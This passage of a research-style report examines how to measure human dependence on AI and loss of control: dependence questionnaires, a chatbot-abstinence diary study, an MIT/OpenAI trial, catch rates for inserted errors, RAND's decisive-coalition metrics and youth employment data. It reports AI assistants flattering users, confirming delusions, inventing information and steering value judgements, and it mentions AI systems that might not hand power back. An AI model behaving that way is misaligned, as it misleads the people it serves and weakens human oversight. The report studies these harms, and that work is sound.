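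The immediate tests get a partial grade for measurement, because they record what people can do alone but not whether the skill lasts or carries over to real work. Barcaui's 45-day test and the call-centre outages get a good grade for measurement. For attribution, the randomised comparisons get a good grade, except Liu and colleagues' first experiment, which gets a partial grade because of its exclusions. The call-centre study, the Chinese study and all comparisons between people who chose different ways of using AI also get a partial grade.

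## Personal dependence on chatbots

Exams and drills test how people work, but many people also use chatbots for everyday decisions or companionship. Losing access to the chatbot may cause them distress or isolation as well as lost output. These harms also count as dependence, but they are harder to observe than a fall in the number of scans a clinic reads.

### Heavy use and harmful dependence

Three people who each send a chatbot 40 messages a day could have identical usage logs but differ in whether and how they depend on it. One is the translator from the earlier example, who could stop tomorrow. Another is a shopkeeper who saves two hours of paperwork a day and would be much worse off without the chatbot. The third is a student who has stopped calling friends, has tried twice to cut down and panics when the service is unavailable.

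Failed attempts to cut down, distress during an outage and turning to the chatbot in place of other people and sources would all help to identify someone who is dependent on it. None of these signs is conclusive alone. A shopkeeper who uses a chatbot for tax returns without being dependent on it would also be upset by an outage on the day a return was due, and someone who stops asking an unhelpful colleague for advice may be better off.

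Researchers use the word "dependence" in different ways. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), a paper on software engineers, treats dependence as a practical adaptation that isn't necessarily a problem. It defines overreliance as trusting a system beyond its capabilities, and addiction as losing control and continuing to use the system even when doing so interferes with responsibilities or well-being.

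The text of conversations provides more evidence of dependence than message counts do. *Who's in Charge?* uses an AI classifier to detect explicit statements of dependence, such as a user writing that they used to ask friends but now ask only the AI. Such a statement is strong evidence, but many people who have stopped seeing friends would never mention it to a chatbot.

### Questionnaires

*LLM-D12* (Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) presents a 12-item questionnaire on dependence on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. Six items measure instrumental dependency, which is reliance on AI for tasks and decisions, such as "Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions." The other six measure relationship dependency, such as "I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion." People answer each item on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly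 agree), so each half gives a score between 6 and 36.

The researchers began with 26 items and surveyed 526 UK users. They used a random half of the sample to find groups of items that people tended to answer alike, then checked the grouping on the other half. Two groups fitted the answers much better than one. People with higher scores also reported more signs of internet addiction and more trust in AI. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version* (Tran, El-Haj and colleagues, 2026) found the same two groups among 386 users in Spain.

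These checks show that the items belong together, but not that people with high scores would cope badly without AI, because nobody took the AI away from them. Seven of the original items failed an early statistical check. One of these, about performing equally well without the AI, was probably the closest to a question about unaided performance. All seven were worded in reverse, which may have confused people.

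The total score can also hide the difference between usefulness and dependence. *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version* (2026) instructs researchers to add up the answers. Only two of the six instrumental items ask how people feel about making decisions without AI. The other four ask, for example, whether AI is someone's "go-to" for decisions or makes completing tasks more rewarding. Someone who strongly agrees with those four and strongly disagrees with the other two scores 4 × 6 + 2 × 1 = 26. Someone who strongly agrees with the two items about being without AI and is lukewarm about the rest can get the same score.

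The LLM Dependence Scale has 18 items on functional dependence, which concerns tasks, and existential dependence, which concerns identity and emotional attachment. Li, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *The association between large language model dependence and academic anxiety*, quote the item "I believe that large language models possess all the functions I expect." A satisfied user could agree with this without being dependent. They surveyed 473 nursing students in China using 11 of the items, and the answers were highly consistent with one another. Students with higher scores were slightly more anxious about their studies, but anxious students may turn to AI more, and the survey did not ask how often or why they used it.

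Other questionnaires ask more directly about signs of harm. One item in the AIDep-22 scale, described in *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates*, asks whether people have tried to reduce their use and never succeeded for long. In *Measuring AI-Chatbot Emotional Dependence*, Wei, Chueng and Liu (2026) tested a five-item scale, meant to separate emotional dependence from task use and time spent, on 5,855 people. This separation is useful because scales built on addiction symptoms may confuse emotional dependence with practical dependence, as *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns.

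Some psychologists think that measuring chatbot use as an addiction turns ordinary habits into an illness. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, count at least four scales of "ChatGPT addiction", all modelled on criteria for substance use. They argue that research on chatbots lacks the convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, distress and functional impairment needed to call a behaviour addictive. Yankouskaya and colleagues partly agree, writing that dependency does not necessarily indicate dysfunction. This criticism is a good reason not to diagnose anyone from a questionnaire, but it is a weaker objection to measuring dependence, because a person who can't plan a week without a chatbot has lost an option whether or not they are ill.

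### Four days without chatbots

Taking the chatbot away is a more direct test. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked frequent users in South Korea to avoid LLMs for four consecutive working days. They analysed diaries and interviews from ten people: six students, a DJ, a content creator, a junior developer and a private English teacher. They excluded an eleventh who had not followed the rules.

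Participants went back to search engines, which they found slow and tiring. They accepted rougher writing, and some worked overtime. Some asked other people for help. Many had come to see asking for help as a burden on others, but two found people more helpful than AI. Others dropped tasks or put them off until the study ended. Participants also reported benefits, including a clearer understanding of their work and a stronger feeling that it was their own.

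For most tasks, participants still had a substitute, though it was slower or gave worse results. The clearest exception was a student who had never done a coding task without ChatGPT and thought she couldn't. She said she would not have taken part if a coding assignment had been due that week. Her remark suggests that the study may understate dependence, since people who can't go four days without AI are unlikely to volunteer.

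The participants' frequency of use was a poor guide to their questionnaire scores. The content creator used LLMs more than 20 times a day but had the lowest instrumental score, 16. The English teacher used them six to ten times a day and scored 26. The ten participants averaged 24, only about three points above the average in the original UK sample, although the researchers had looked for people with high dependence.

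The study shows what people do without AI better than it measures how much they lose. It had no comparison group and did not measure output, and participants could postpone work because they knew when the four days would end. The number of diary entries also doesn't indicate how often participants wanted to use AI, because the researchers asked for at least five entries a day and collected 200, exactly the minimum for ten people over four days.

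Oh and colleagues interpret the difficulties as a sign that work has adapted to AI, not as personal failings. One participant's professor had told him to use an LLM to get paperwork over with. Another said that anyone who avoids these tools is the only one losing out. When everyone else at work moves at the speed AI allows, a person who is able to work without a chatbot may fall too far behind by doing so.

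### The price of giving up a chatbot

Economists can also measure how much a chatbot matters to people by asking what payment they would require to give it up for a month. The answers are more credible if the researchers actually pay some participants and check that they stop. But a high figure, like a large loss of output in an outage, can reflect a large benefit, harmful dependence or both:

Payment required = (V − N) + (N − W)

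V is the value of the person's situation with the chatbot, W is its value after they give the chatbot up, and N is the value it would have had if they had never used one. The first bracket is the benefit of having the chatbot. The second is how much worse off the person is after giving it up than if they had never used one.

Suppose a tutor earns $2,300 a month using a chatbot. She would have earned $2,000 if she had never used one, but she would earn only $1,900 if she stopped now, because she has forgotten how to plan lessons. If she cares only about income, she would need $400 a month to give up the chatbot, of which $300 reflects its benefit and $100 reflects her lost skill. A second tutor also earns $2,300 with a chatbot, but he would earn $1,900 whether he stopped now or had never used one. He would also need $400, all of which reflects benefit.

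The figure can also rise because other people adopt chatbots. If all the other tutors offer instant feedback, a tutor who gives up her chatbot could lose pupils. She might then demand a high payment to stop using it, even if she would prefer that no tutor used one.

Researchers can look for impaired control by offering people a free limit on their future chatbot use. Someone who demands $400 to stop today but chooses a strict limit for next month seems to want to use the chatbot less than they do. The translator and the shopkeeper would have little reason to accept the limit.

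The diary study gives a rough idea of how much its participants needed to be paid to avoid LLMs. Each of the ten received about $48 for doing so, keeping the diary and giving an interview, so none required more than that. But the student's remark about her coding assignment suggests that she would have required much more in a different week.

### The four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI

The largest experiment on emotional dependence covered here is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Seven of its authors worked at MIT and four at OpenAI. They asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person one of three versions (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) and one of three types of conversation topic (personal, non-personal or open-ended),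 which made nine groups.

Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent socialising with people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use (compulsive use with harmful consequences). The emotional dependence scale runs from 1 to 5 and covers how much people feel they need the chatbot and how distressed they are when separated from it. The average score was only 1.45 after the first week.

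| Comparison | Main result | Assigned at random? |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging voice or text | 6.2 minutes of use a day, against 4.4 for text | Yes |
| Engaging voice or text, adjusted for time spent | Emotional dependence 0.11 lower with the voice | Only partly |
| Personal or open-ended topics, adjusted for time spent | Emotional dependence 0.06 lower and loneliness 0.03 higher with personal topics | Only partly |
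| More or less daily use | Heavier users were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end | No |

Adjusting for time weakens the comparisons between groups. The engaging voice led people to spend about 40% more time with the chatbot than text did. If extra time makes people more dependent, comparing people who spent equal time removes part of the voice's effect. People who chatted by text for six minutes a day were also keener than most text users, which could make text look worse than it is. Comparing everyone in each group, however long they talked, would avoid both problems.

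The results for heavy use are even weaker evidence of cause, because participants chose how long to talk. The researchers accounted for participants' initial loneliness, but someone who became lonelier after a break-up in the second week might then have talked to the chatbot more. The link may also run both ways. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a meta-analysis of 21 papers that concluded this about chatbot use and loneliness.

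Loneliness and socialising both fell very slightly across all the groups. Every group used a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain this, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge. They first measured emotional dependence after a week of use, so they would have missed any change in that week. A stronger trial would include a group without a chatbot and cap daily use for a random half of the others. Researchers could then end access for some participants and observe how they coped, which they can't learn from a questionnaire about separation.

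The trial also provides limited evidence about companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, whose chatbots act as friends or partners. Nearly 72% of participants had never used one. Participants who had used one tended to finish the trial with higher emotional dependence, but people who form attachments easily may be more drawn to such apps. Fang and colleagues cite data showing that users spend about four times as long with companion chatbots as with ChatGPT. Time alone is a poor guide to harm, however, and they also cite research on video games in which intensely involved players fared better than lonely people who played casually.

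*Uncovering the nexus between attitudes toward LLMs* found a similar pattern among 526 people in the UK. One group of users scored higher on relationship dependency and found AI more helpful in their personal lives, but also reported more depression and anxiety. These people may have turned to chatbots because they were already unhappy, and the chatbots may have helped. A chatbot can give an isolated person more company, and it narrows their options only if it replaces people they would otherwise have talked to.

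### The retirement of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model used in the trial, with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Some users protested that they had lost a companion, and within days the company restored the old model for paying customers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

The protesters could still use a newer OpenAI model or a competitor's chatbot. Their distress is evidence of attachment to one product they saw as irreplaceable, rather than of dependence on chatbots in general. A count of available chatbots would not have shown this loss. GPT-5 was a close substitute for someone who used GPT-4o to summarise documents, but it may not have been a substitute at all for someone who valued GPT-4o's manner.

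The public reactions can't show how common such attachment was. People who felt bereaved had a strong reason to post, while those who didn't notice the change had none. If a product has 100 million users and one in 1,000 is badly upset, that is 100,000 people, enough to fill many forums. Some complaints may also have been about work, since a new model can make carefully tuned prompts work less well. Surveying a random sample of users before and after a retirement would give a much better estimate, especially if researchers also asked a month later whether people had found a replacement.

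### Polls of workers

Companies also commission polls on whether workers rely too much on AI. "Too much" has no fixed meaning, so the answers may reflect guilt more than dependence. A radiologist who uses AI for every scan but could easily stop might say yes. Another who can no longer read a scan alone might say no because the software has never failed.

Attitudes can also change while dependence stays the same. One participant in the diary study used to consider using LLMs cheating but now sees avoiding them as a disadvantage. If many workers changed their minds like this, the share who say they rely too much on AI could fall even as more of them became unable to work without it.

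Poll sponsors may also have a commercial interest in the results. Headlines about over-reliance help companies sell AI training, and evidence that everybody uses AI helps companies that sell it. Oh and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by LinkedIn and Microsoft, which sells AI tools. Three-quarters of the knowledge workers surveyed said they used AI at work, but this measures adoption, not dependence. A sponsor can also choose the questions, recruit people who already use AI and publish only the most striking answers. Publishing the full questionnaire and recruitment method would help, but the poll would still not test whether anyone could manage without AI.

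Questionnaire items about distress or failed attempts to cut down get a partial grade for measurement, as do the scales in the MIT and OpenAI trial. Total scores that mix these items with items about usefulness get a poor grade. The payment people require to give up a chatbot also gets a poor grade, because it can rise simply when the product improves. The diary study gets a partial grade because participants went without LLMs, but only briefly, and they could postpone their work. Public reactions to the retirement of GPT-4o are a partial measure of attachment among the people who protested and a poor measure of how common it was. Company polls get a poor grade.

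For attribution, the trial gets a good grade only for its finding that voice increased the time people spent with the chatbot. Its adjusted comparisons and its results for heavy users get a partial grade. The diary study gets a partial grade for the disruption during the four days and a poor one for participants' belief that AI had held back their skills. The reactions to GPT-4o's retirement get a partial grade because they came soon after it. The questionnaire surveys and company polls get a poor grade because they record what people report at one point in time.

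## Deference to AI and the human share of decisions

Deference means accepting an AI system's output or advice without independent judgement. A radiologist can have the skill to read scans and the authority to overrule the software, yet sign every report it produces without looking at the scan. On paper, a human still makes the decision, and staffing records and skill tests may show no problem even when deference is complete.

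People defer to doctors and calculators because checking everything would waste time, and *Who's in Charge?* treats deference as neither harmful in itself nor a sign of disempowerment. A radiologist who chooses not to examine a scan still has the option, but loses it if the clinic allows only ten seconds per scan or the software never shows the scans it has classed as normal. Researchers therefore need to know both whether people exercise judgement and whether they are able to.

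### Advice from a chatbot

The main evidence on individuals comes from the same study. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic when they wrote it, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*. The team analysed 1,499,397 randomly chosen conversations from Claude's consumer service, from 12 to 19 December 2025.

The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. For example, if a user asks whether their partner is manipulative, Claude might say yes after hearing only one side, which could give the user a false belief. It might declare that self-protection matters more than the relationship, which replaces the user's own value judgement. Or it might write a break-up message that the user sends unchanged.

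A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated these from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. Anthropic's summary of the study gives the following rates of severe distortion.

| What the conversation could distort | What counts as severe | Rate | Approximate number in the sample |
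|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 | 1,150 |
| Value judgements | The user systematically hands moral judgement to Claude | 1 in 2,100 | 710 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | 250 |

Mild cases were much more common, occurring in 1 in 70 to 1 in 50 conversations. Moderate or severe potential for distortion appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of all conversations.

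To check Opus's ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, for 350 ratings in total. Opus matched 74% of them exactly and came within one level on 96%. The 96% is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because on a four-level scale, a classifier that always answered "moderate" would be within one level of every rating except "none".

Fifty conversations are also far too few to check the rarest category. If Opus wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 6,000 as severe, those mistakes alone could account for the whole severe rate for actions. The first filter, however, lowers the rates. In a separate test, it discarded about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe. The researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

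### Ratings before and after users act

Users can give a conversation a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more approval than average. Approval was below average when the text suggested that users had acted against their own values, for example when a user sent a message Claude had drafted and then wrote "it wasn't me". But the researchers often identified such cases by looking for regret, so the low ratings partly reflect how the cases were selected.

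Users who had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it still rated their conversations above average. People who have been misled usually don't know it, so a satisfaction survey would miss them.

This also matters for training, because AI companies use human ratings to teach models which answers people prefer. The researchers tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which score possible answers during training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite distorting replies. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not change the rate of such replies much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a related problem in which models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating incorrect beliefs, yet did about as well as other models on standard tests.

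The thumbs data also provide the only evidence of a trend. Among more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards personal conversations can't fully explain the increase. New Claude models came out at about the same time, but the increase took several months.

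A change in what people choose to rate could produce the same trend. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rated conversations have potential for distortion, and 300 others are complaints about basic mistakes. If a better model reduces those complaints to 100, the same 50 conversations rise from 5% to 6.25% of the total.

### What the conversations leave out

A conversation can have potential for distortion without causing harm. Someone who asks Claude for a break-up message may have already decided to leave and want help only with the wording. The researchers found signs in the text that users had acted on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had taken actions they didn't endorse in 0.018%. Both figures are probably too low, because few people return to tell a chatbot that they regret what they did.

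The study also covers only one company's product and analyzes each conversation separately rather than following users over time. It has no baseline, so it can't show whether Claude's users would have received better advice elsewhere, such as from friends, who also call people's partners "toxic" and tell them to leave.

*Who's in Charge?* also cites research that comes closer to testing cause and effect. Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that people became less willing to repair a conflict after talking to an AI that flattered them. A randomised trial by Luettgau and colleagues (2025) found that people readily followed an AI's personal advice but that doing so didn't improve their well-being. Neither result shows how often such effects occur in ordinary use.

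### Catch rates and inserted errors

At work, the usual safeguard is a person who approves or rejects what the AI produces. The catch rate is the share of deliberately inserted errors that this reviewer stops:

Catch rate = inserted errors stopped / errors inserted

Suppose two radiologists each review 1,000 AI reports, of which 20 are wrong. The careful one rejects 18 of the wrong reports and two correct ones. The careless one never opens a scan and rejects 20 reports because their formatting looks odd. Both approve 98% of the reports, so their records look the same. The clinic then secretly adds 50 wrong reports to each radiologist's work. The careful radiologist rejects 45 of them, for a catch rate of 90%, while the careless one rejects one, or 2%.

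Boudreaux's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (RAND, 2026) suggests tracking how often humans override AI recommendations and how much time they have to decide. Override rates are much easier to collect than catch rates, but like approval rates, they also depend on how often the AI is wrong. If the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, a perfect reviewer's override rate falls by the same amount, and a manager could mistake this for growing deference.

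A reviewer who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%, so the clinic must also count the sound reports that each reviewer rejects. Fifty errors give only a rough estimate, with a 95% range of about 79% to 96% for the careful radiologist. Adding all 50 at once would raise the share of wrong reports from 2% to almost 7%, which might make reviewers more alert than usual. Spreading them over several months would avoid this, but someone must remove any that reviewers miss before they reach a patient.

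The reviewer must also act in time for an error to count as stopped. The commenter mentioned earlier, on *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, listed slow responses among the ways oversight fails.

### An experiment with 2,784 reviewers

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran the data-labelling experiment mentioned at the start of this report. They asked online workers in the United States to check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had written these suggested figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Each worker checked ten tables, and the results come from the last seven, four of which had a wrong suggestion.

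The catch rate depended heavily on the type of error. Workers caught 82% of miscopied figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught just 31% of errors that they could recognise only by understanding the rules for counting emissions, a weakness that an average across all error types would have hidden.

The researchers required a random half of the workers to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. These workers let more errors through but rejected fewer correct suggestions. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other workers, but this difference disappeared in a fuller statistical analysis. A clinic that looked only at catch rates would conclude that the requirement had made its reviewers worse.

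Workers who saw three wrong suggestions at the start were not clearly more alert afterwards than those who saw three correct ones. A bonus for the most accurate 10% also made no clear difference, though it was only £0.75. Workers' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than demographic factors did, and sceptics caught more errors.

Review time was an unreliable sign of care. Workers spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 on correct ones, and time spent had almost no simple correlation with accuracy, although the fuller analysis linked longer times to better results. A minimum review time might therefore prevent the most careless approvals, but it wouldn't show that workers had checked the suggestions carefully.

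Low catch rates don't always mean deference. One table had a correct suggestion that looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with the rules, and only 21% of workers handled it correctly. These people weren't trusting the AI too much. They didn't know the answer. (Experienced professionals can end up in the same position if they lose the skill needed to check.)

Researchers can separate errors caused by AI suggestions from errors people would make on their own by giving a similar group the same cases without suggestions. Suppose that group gets 85% of the cases right, while reviewers who see wrong suggestions reject 60% of them. The suggestions account for the 25-percentage-point gap, and people would have got the other 15% of cases wrong anyway. Beck and colleagues had no group without suggestions, so their results can't show how much the AI reduced people's use of their own judgement.

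### When people defer too little

Overriding the AI more often can also make decisions worse. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports an experiment on whether people ignore AI advice because they care how they look to others. Participants knew that the AI was right 85% of the time. When they overrode it, their own answers were right only about 25% of the time. The treated group followed the AI 4.5 percentage points less often than the other group, and its accuracy was 2.7 points lower, at 78.2%.

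The two figures are consistent, because each time someone replaced the AI's answer with their own, their chance of being right fell by about 60 percentage points, and 4.5% of 60 is 2.7. An override rate would have correctly shown that the treated group was more independent, but not that its members were worse at the task. A catch rate together with a count of sound advice rejected would have revealed the problem.

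### Who can settle a decision

An institution can lose control of a decision even if every reviewer is attentive, because its rules may give the AI a power that no reviewer can overrule. Moon and Boudreaux try to measure this with social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A decisive coalition is a group that can settle a matter when its members agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if it can no longer decide when any member leaves.

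Their three metrics are the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and the mix of humans and AI systems in them. For example, a bank's loan committee has three members, A, B and C, and any two can approve or reject a loan. The bank then introduces an AI credit score, S, with a veto, so approval now requires two human votes and a passing score.

| | Before the score | After: approving a loan | After: rejecting a loan |
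|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal coalitions | AB, AC, BC | ABS, ACS, BCS | AB, AC, BC, or S alone |
| Size of the smallest | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| All decisive coalitions | 4 of 7 possible groups | 4 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Can humans decide without the AI? | Yes | No | Yes |

The committee can still refuse any applicant, but it can no longer lend to one who fails the score, even if all three members want to. Every approved loan still has at least two human votes, so a record of who approved each loan would show no change.

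The smallest group that can approve a loan has grown from two to three, but the added member is the AI, so size alone would be a misleading measure of participation. Moon and Boudreaux also recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes decisions. A rule requiring two humans in every approval would still have allowed this veto. The bank would need a stronger rule, such as letting a unanimous committee overrule the score.

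The metrics also don't record how often the AI uses its power, so the table is the same whether the score fails 2 or 60 of every 100 applicants. The metrics miss habitual deference too. If the score were only advisory but the committee always followed it, the minimal coalitions would be the same three pairs of humans as before the bank introduced the score. Only a test with inserted errors would show that the humans had stopped deciding.

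### Three pathways and an end state

Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways AI can reduce human control. One is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part in decisions, as when the bank cuts its committee to one member. Another is AI enfranchisement, in which an AI system joins the groups that decide, as when the score gained a veto.

Boudreaux considers the third, agenda control, the most subtle. Here the AI has no vote but determines which options people see. Suppose the bank receives 1,000 applications and software passes 100 of them to the committee, which approves 60. The committee decides freely about those 100 but never hears of the other 900, so without a test nobody at the bank would have reason to think anything was missing. The bank could run such a test by showing the committee a random 50 of the 900. If the committee would have approved ten, the software is probably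 screening out about 180 applications that the committee would have approved.

The end state in the model is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. The bank would reach it if the score alone determined which loans were approved or rejected. A human manager with sole authority would also fit this description, so the coalition's membership matters as well as the number of coalitions.

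Moon and Boudreaux treat this end state as irreversible. Boudreaux's reasons are that expertise would be lost, that AI systems in control might not hand power back, and that removing them could be very expensive. But a bank that automates all its lending could still reverse the decision if its directors kept the power to do so and it had people who could assess loans. Whether a loss is permanent depends on who can change the rules, and changing them is a separate decision with its own decisive coalitions.

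Researchers have not yet put data from real organisations into the model. In June 2026, Boudreaux said the team was still developing "agency audits" to assess how new AI models might affect human decision-making. A bank could list its formal voting rules in an afternoon, but finding out who really settles a decision would take much longer, because informal influence doesn't appear in the rules.

### Delegating a task without losing the choice

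AI companies can see how much work users hand over, but not whether users keep control of it. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, has distinguished automation, in which Claude does a whole task, from augmentation, in which the user and Claude work on it together. The January 2026 report added a measure of how much autonomy users give Claude, and the June 2026 report rates this from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme").

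In the June data, autonomy averaged 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, than in its chat and Cowork products. About two-thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more of the work on the same kinds of task, and the rest because they produced different things. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article involved 13 rounds of discussion, while the median Claude Code session contained a single human prompt. The autonomy gap narrowed but remained when the products used the same model, Sonnet.

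A person can still express a clear choice in a single prompt. For example, a writer might supply a detailed outline, read the result closely and throw it away if it's poor. This writer delegates more of the work than one who exchanges 13 messages with Claude and accepts every suggestion, but also makes more of the decisions.

The autonomy score can also mislead, because a person may have much less control over a low-scoring task than a high-scoring one. Translation scores low because the original text largely determines the answer, while building a website scores high because it involves many open choices. But a person who orders a website can open it and ask for changes, while one who can't read the translated language has no way to check the translation.

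Some evidence suggests people stay involved when they use AI for higher-paid work. In work conversations with Claude, tasks from the best-paid third of occupations involved 1.53 times as many turns as those from the worst-paid third, and Claude also produced more text per turn. Anthropic reads this as a sign that AI is adding to human work rather than displacing it, although more turns don't prove that the user made the important decisions.

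Anthropic also linked usage records to a survey of about 9,700 regular users. Those who used Claude in the most automated way were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. This counts against assuming that people who hand over the most work feel they have lost control. It doesn't show that delegation helped them, because they chose to use Claude and to answer the survey, and optimistic people may delegate more readily.

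Delegation can also create choices. Boudreaux says he can now build apps and simulations he never expected to be able to build. He also tries to set out his own ideas before asking a model anything, because he worries he would otherwise accept whatever it gave him.

The catch rate gets a good grade for measurement when the inserted errors resemble real ones and the organisation also counts sound outputs that reviewers reject. The Claude study gets a partial grade because it rates the potential for distortion in single conversations. RAND's coalition metrics also get a partial grade because they track formal authority but miss habitual deference. Approval rates, override rates, review times, delegation shares and autonomy scores get a poor grade.

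For attribution, Beck and colleagues' finding on effort keeps its good grade, and their finding on attitudes gets a partial one. The Claude study gets a poor grade because it has no comparison group and its trend has several possible causes. The Economic Index also gets a poor grade. RAND's model gets no grade until someone applies it to real decisions.

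## Workers' openings, repeated refusals and control over tasks

Testing a clinic's current staff can't measure the job openings lost when the clinic stops hiring junior readers. AI could reduce workers' choices if employers offer fewer jobs, if employers using the same screening software all reject the same applicants, or if software takes over decisions about how people do their work.

### Valuing the jobs a worker could move to

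Economists call the jobs a worker could move to outside options. They help even people who stay where they are, because someone who could leave can bargain over pay or refuse bad conditions. An outside-option index multiplies the chance of moving to each other occupation by its pay, then adds up the results:

O = Σ pⱼ × wⱼ

Here pⱼ is the share of people in the worker's occupation who move to occupation j within a year, and wⱼ is the average pay there. Suppose AI halves a bookkeeper's chances of moving into payroll or customer support.

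| New occupation | Annual pay | Chance of moving before AI | Chance of moving after AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll clerk | $45,000 | 5% | 2.5% |
| Customer-support agent | $38,000 | 4% | 2% |
| Office manager | $60,000 | 3% | 3% |

The index falls 34%, from $5,570 to $3,685, although the bookkeeper still has the same job and salary. AI could also raise the index. If chatbots made IT support easier to learn, and 3% of bookkeepers moved into it each year at $58,000, that would add $1,740 and almost restore the original figure.

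The dollar amounts are useful for comparing years or occupations, but they don't predict anyone's pay. The index also counts only moves that people made. If redundancies pushed twice as many bookkeepers into the original three occupations, the index would double without anyone gaining an opening. Researchers therefore also need to look at hiring, the subject of most of the evidence on AI.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

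The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) updated their 2025 study with records to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. They divided occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11%, while in the other three groups it grew by about 10%. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, so young people's employment in exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups. By the same calculation, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

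The 19% gap opened because employers hired fewer newcomers, not because 19% of young workers lost their jobs. Young workers in exposed jobs became less likely to leave or lose them, and total employment in the age group fell by only 1.9%. The gap was concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where AI mainly complements workers.

Several other causes could explain the decline. US interest rates began rising in March 2022, which made expansion more expensive. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Remote work may have made it harder to train juniors, and school closures may have left graduates less prepared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for some of these factors and measured how much the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations shrank.

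| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Interest rates seem to explain almost none of the gap, but the measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss some of the effect on office work.

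To test whether earlier over-hiring explained the results, the researchers left out technology firms and then computer occupations, and the results barely changed. They also compared employment in exposed jobs with its level before the pandemic. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed ones up to mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The end of the pandemic boom can explain the first 13 points of that fall, but not the other 17.

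Adjusting for education makes the most difference, halving the estimate, and with all three adjustments the gap is no longer statistically significant. If employers want fewer graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, the smaller estimate is better. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. The data can't show which explanation is right.

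The size of the gap may also be specific to ADP's customers, who tend to be larger firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in the payroll data but 2.2 in a national household survey, where the margin of error included zero. The two sources agreed closely on professional, information and financial services and differed most on education, health and public administration. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early, descriptive indicators, not causal estimates. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab continues to update the payroll figures on its *Canaries dashboard*.

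Government records show a similar pattern. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, compared industries within US states and found that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the fifth of industries most exposed to AI in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it remained stable in less exposed industries. Tucker estimates that interest-rate policy could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline. Hiring dropped immediately after the release, although few employers could have reorganised their work around a chatbot within weeks. Some may have paused hiring because they expected AI to do the work, or something else may have changed around the same time.

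### Denmark and the class of 2026

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) looked at which employers had taken up AI. They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI, then linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024. Chatbot users' earnings and hours changed no differently from those of similar non-users, and the researchers could rule out average effects larger than 2%.

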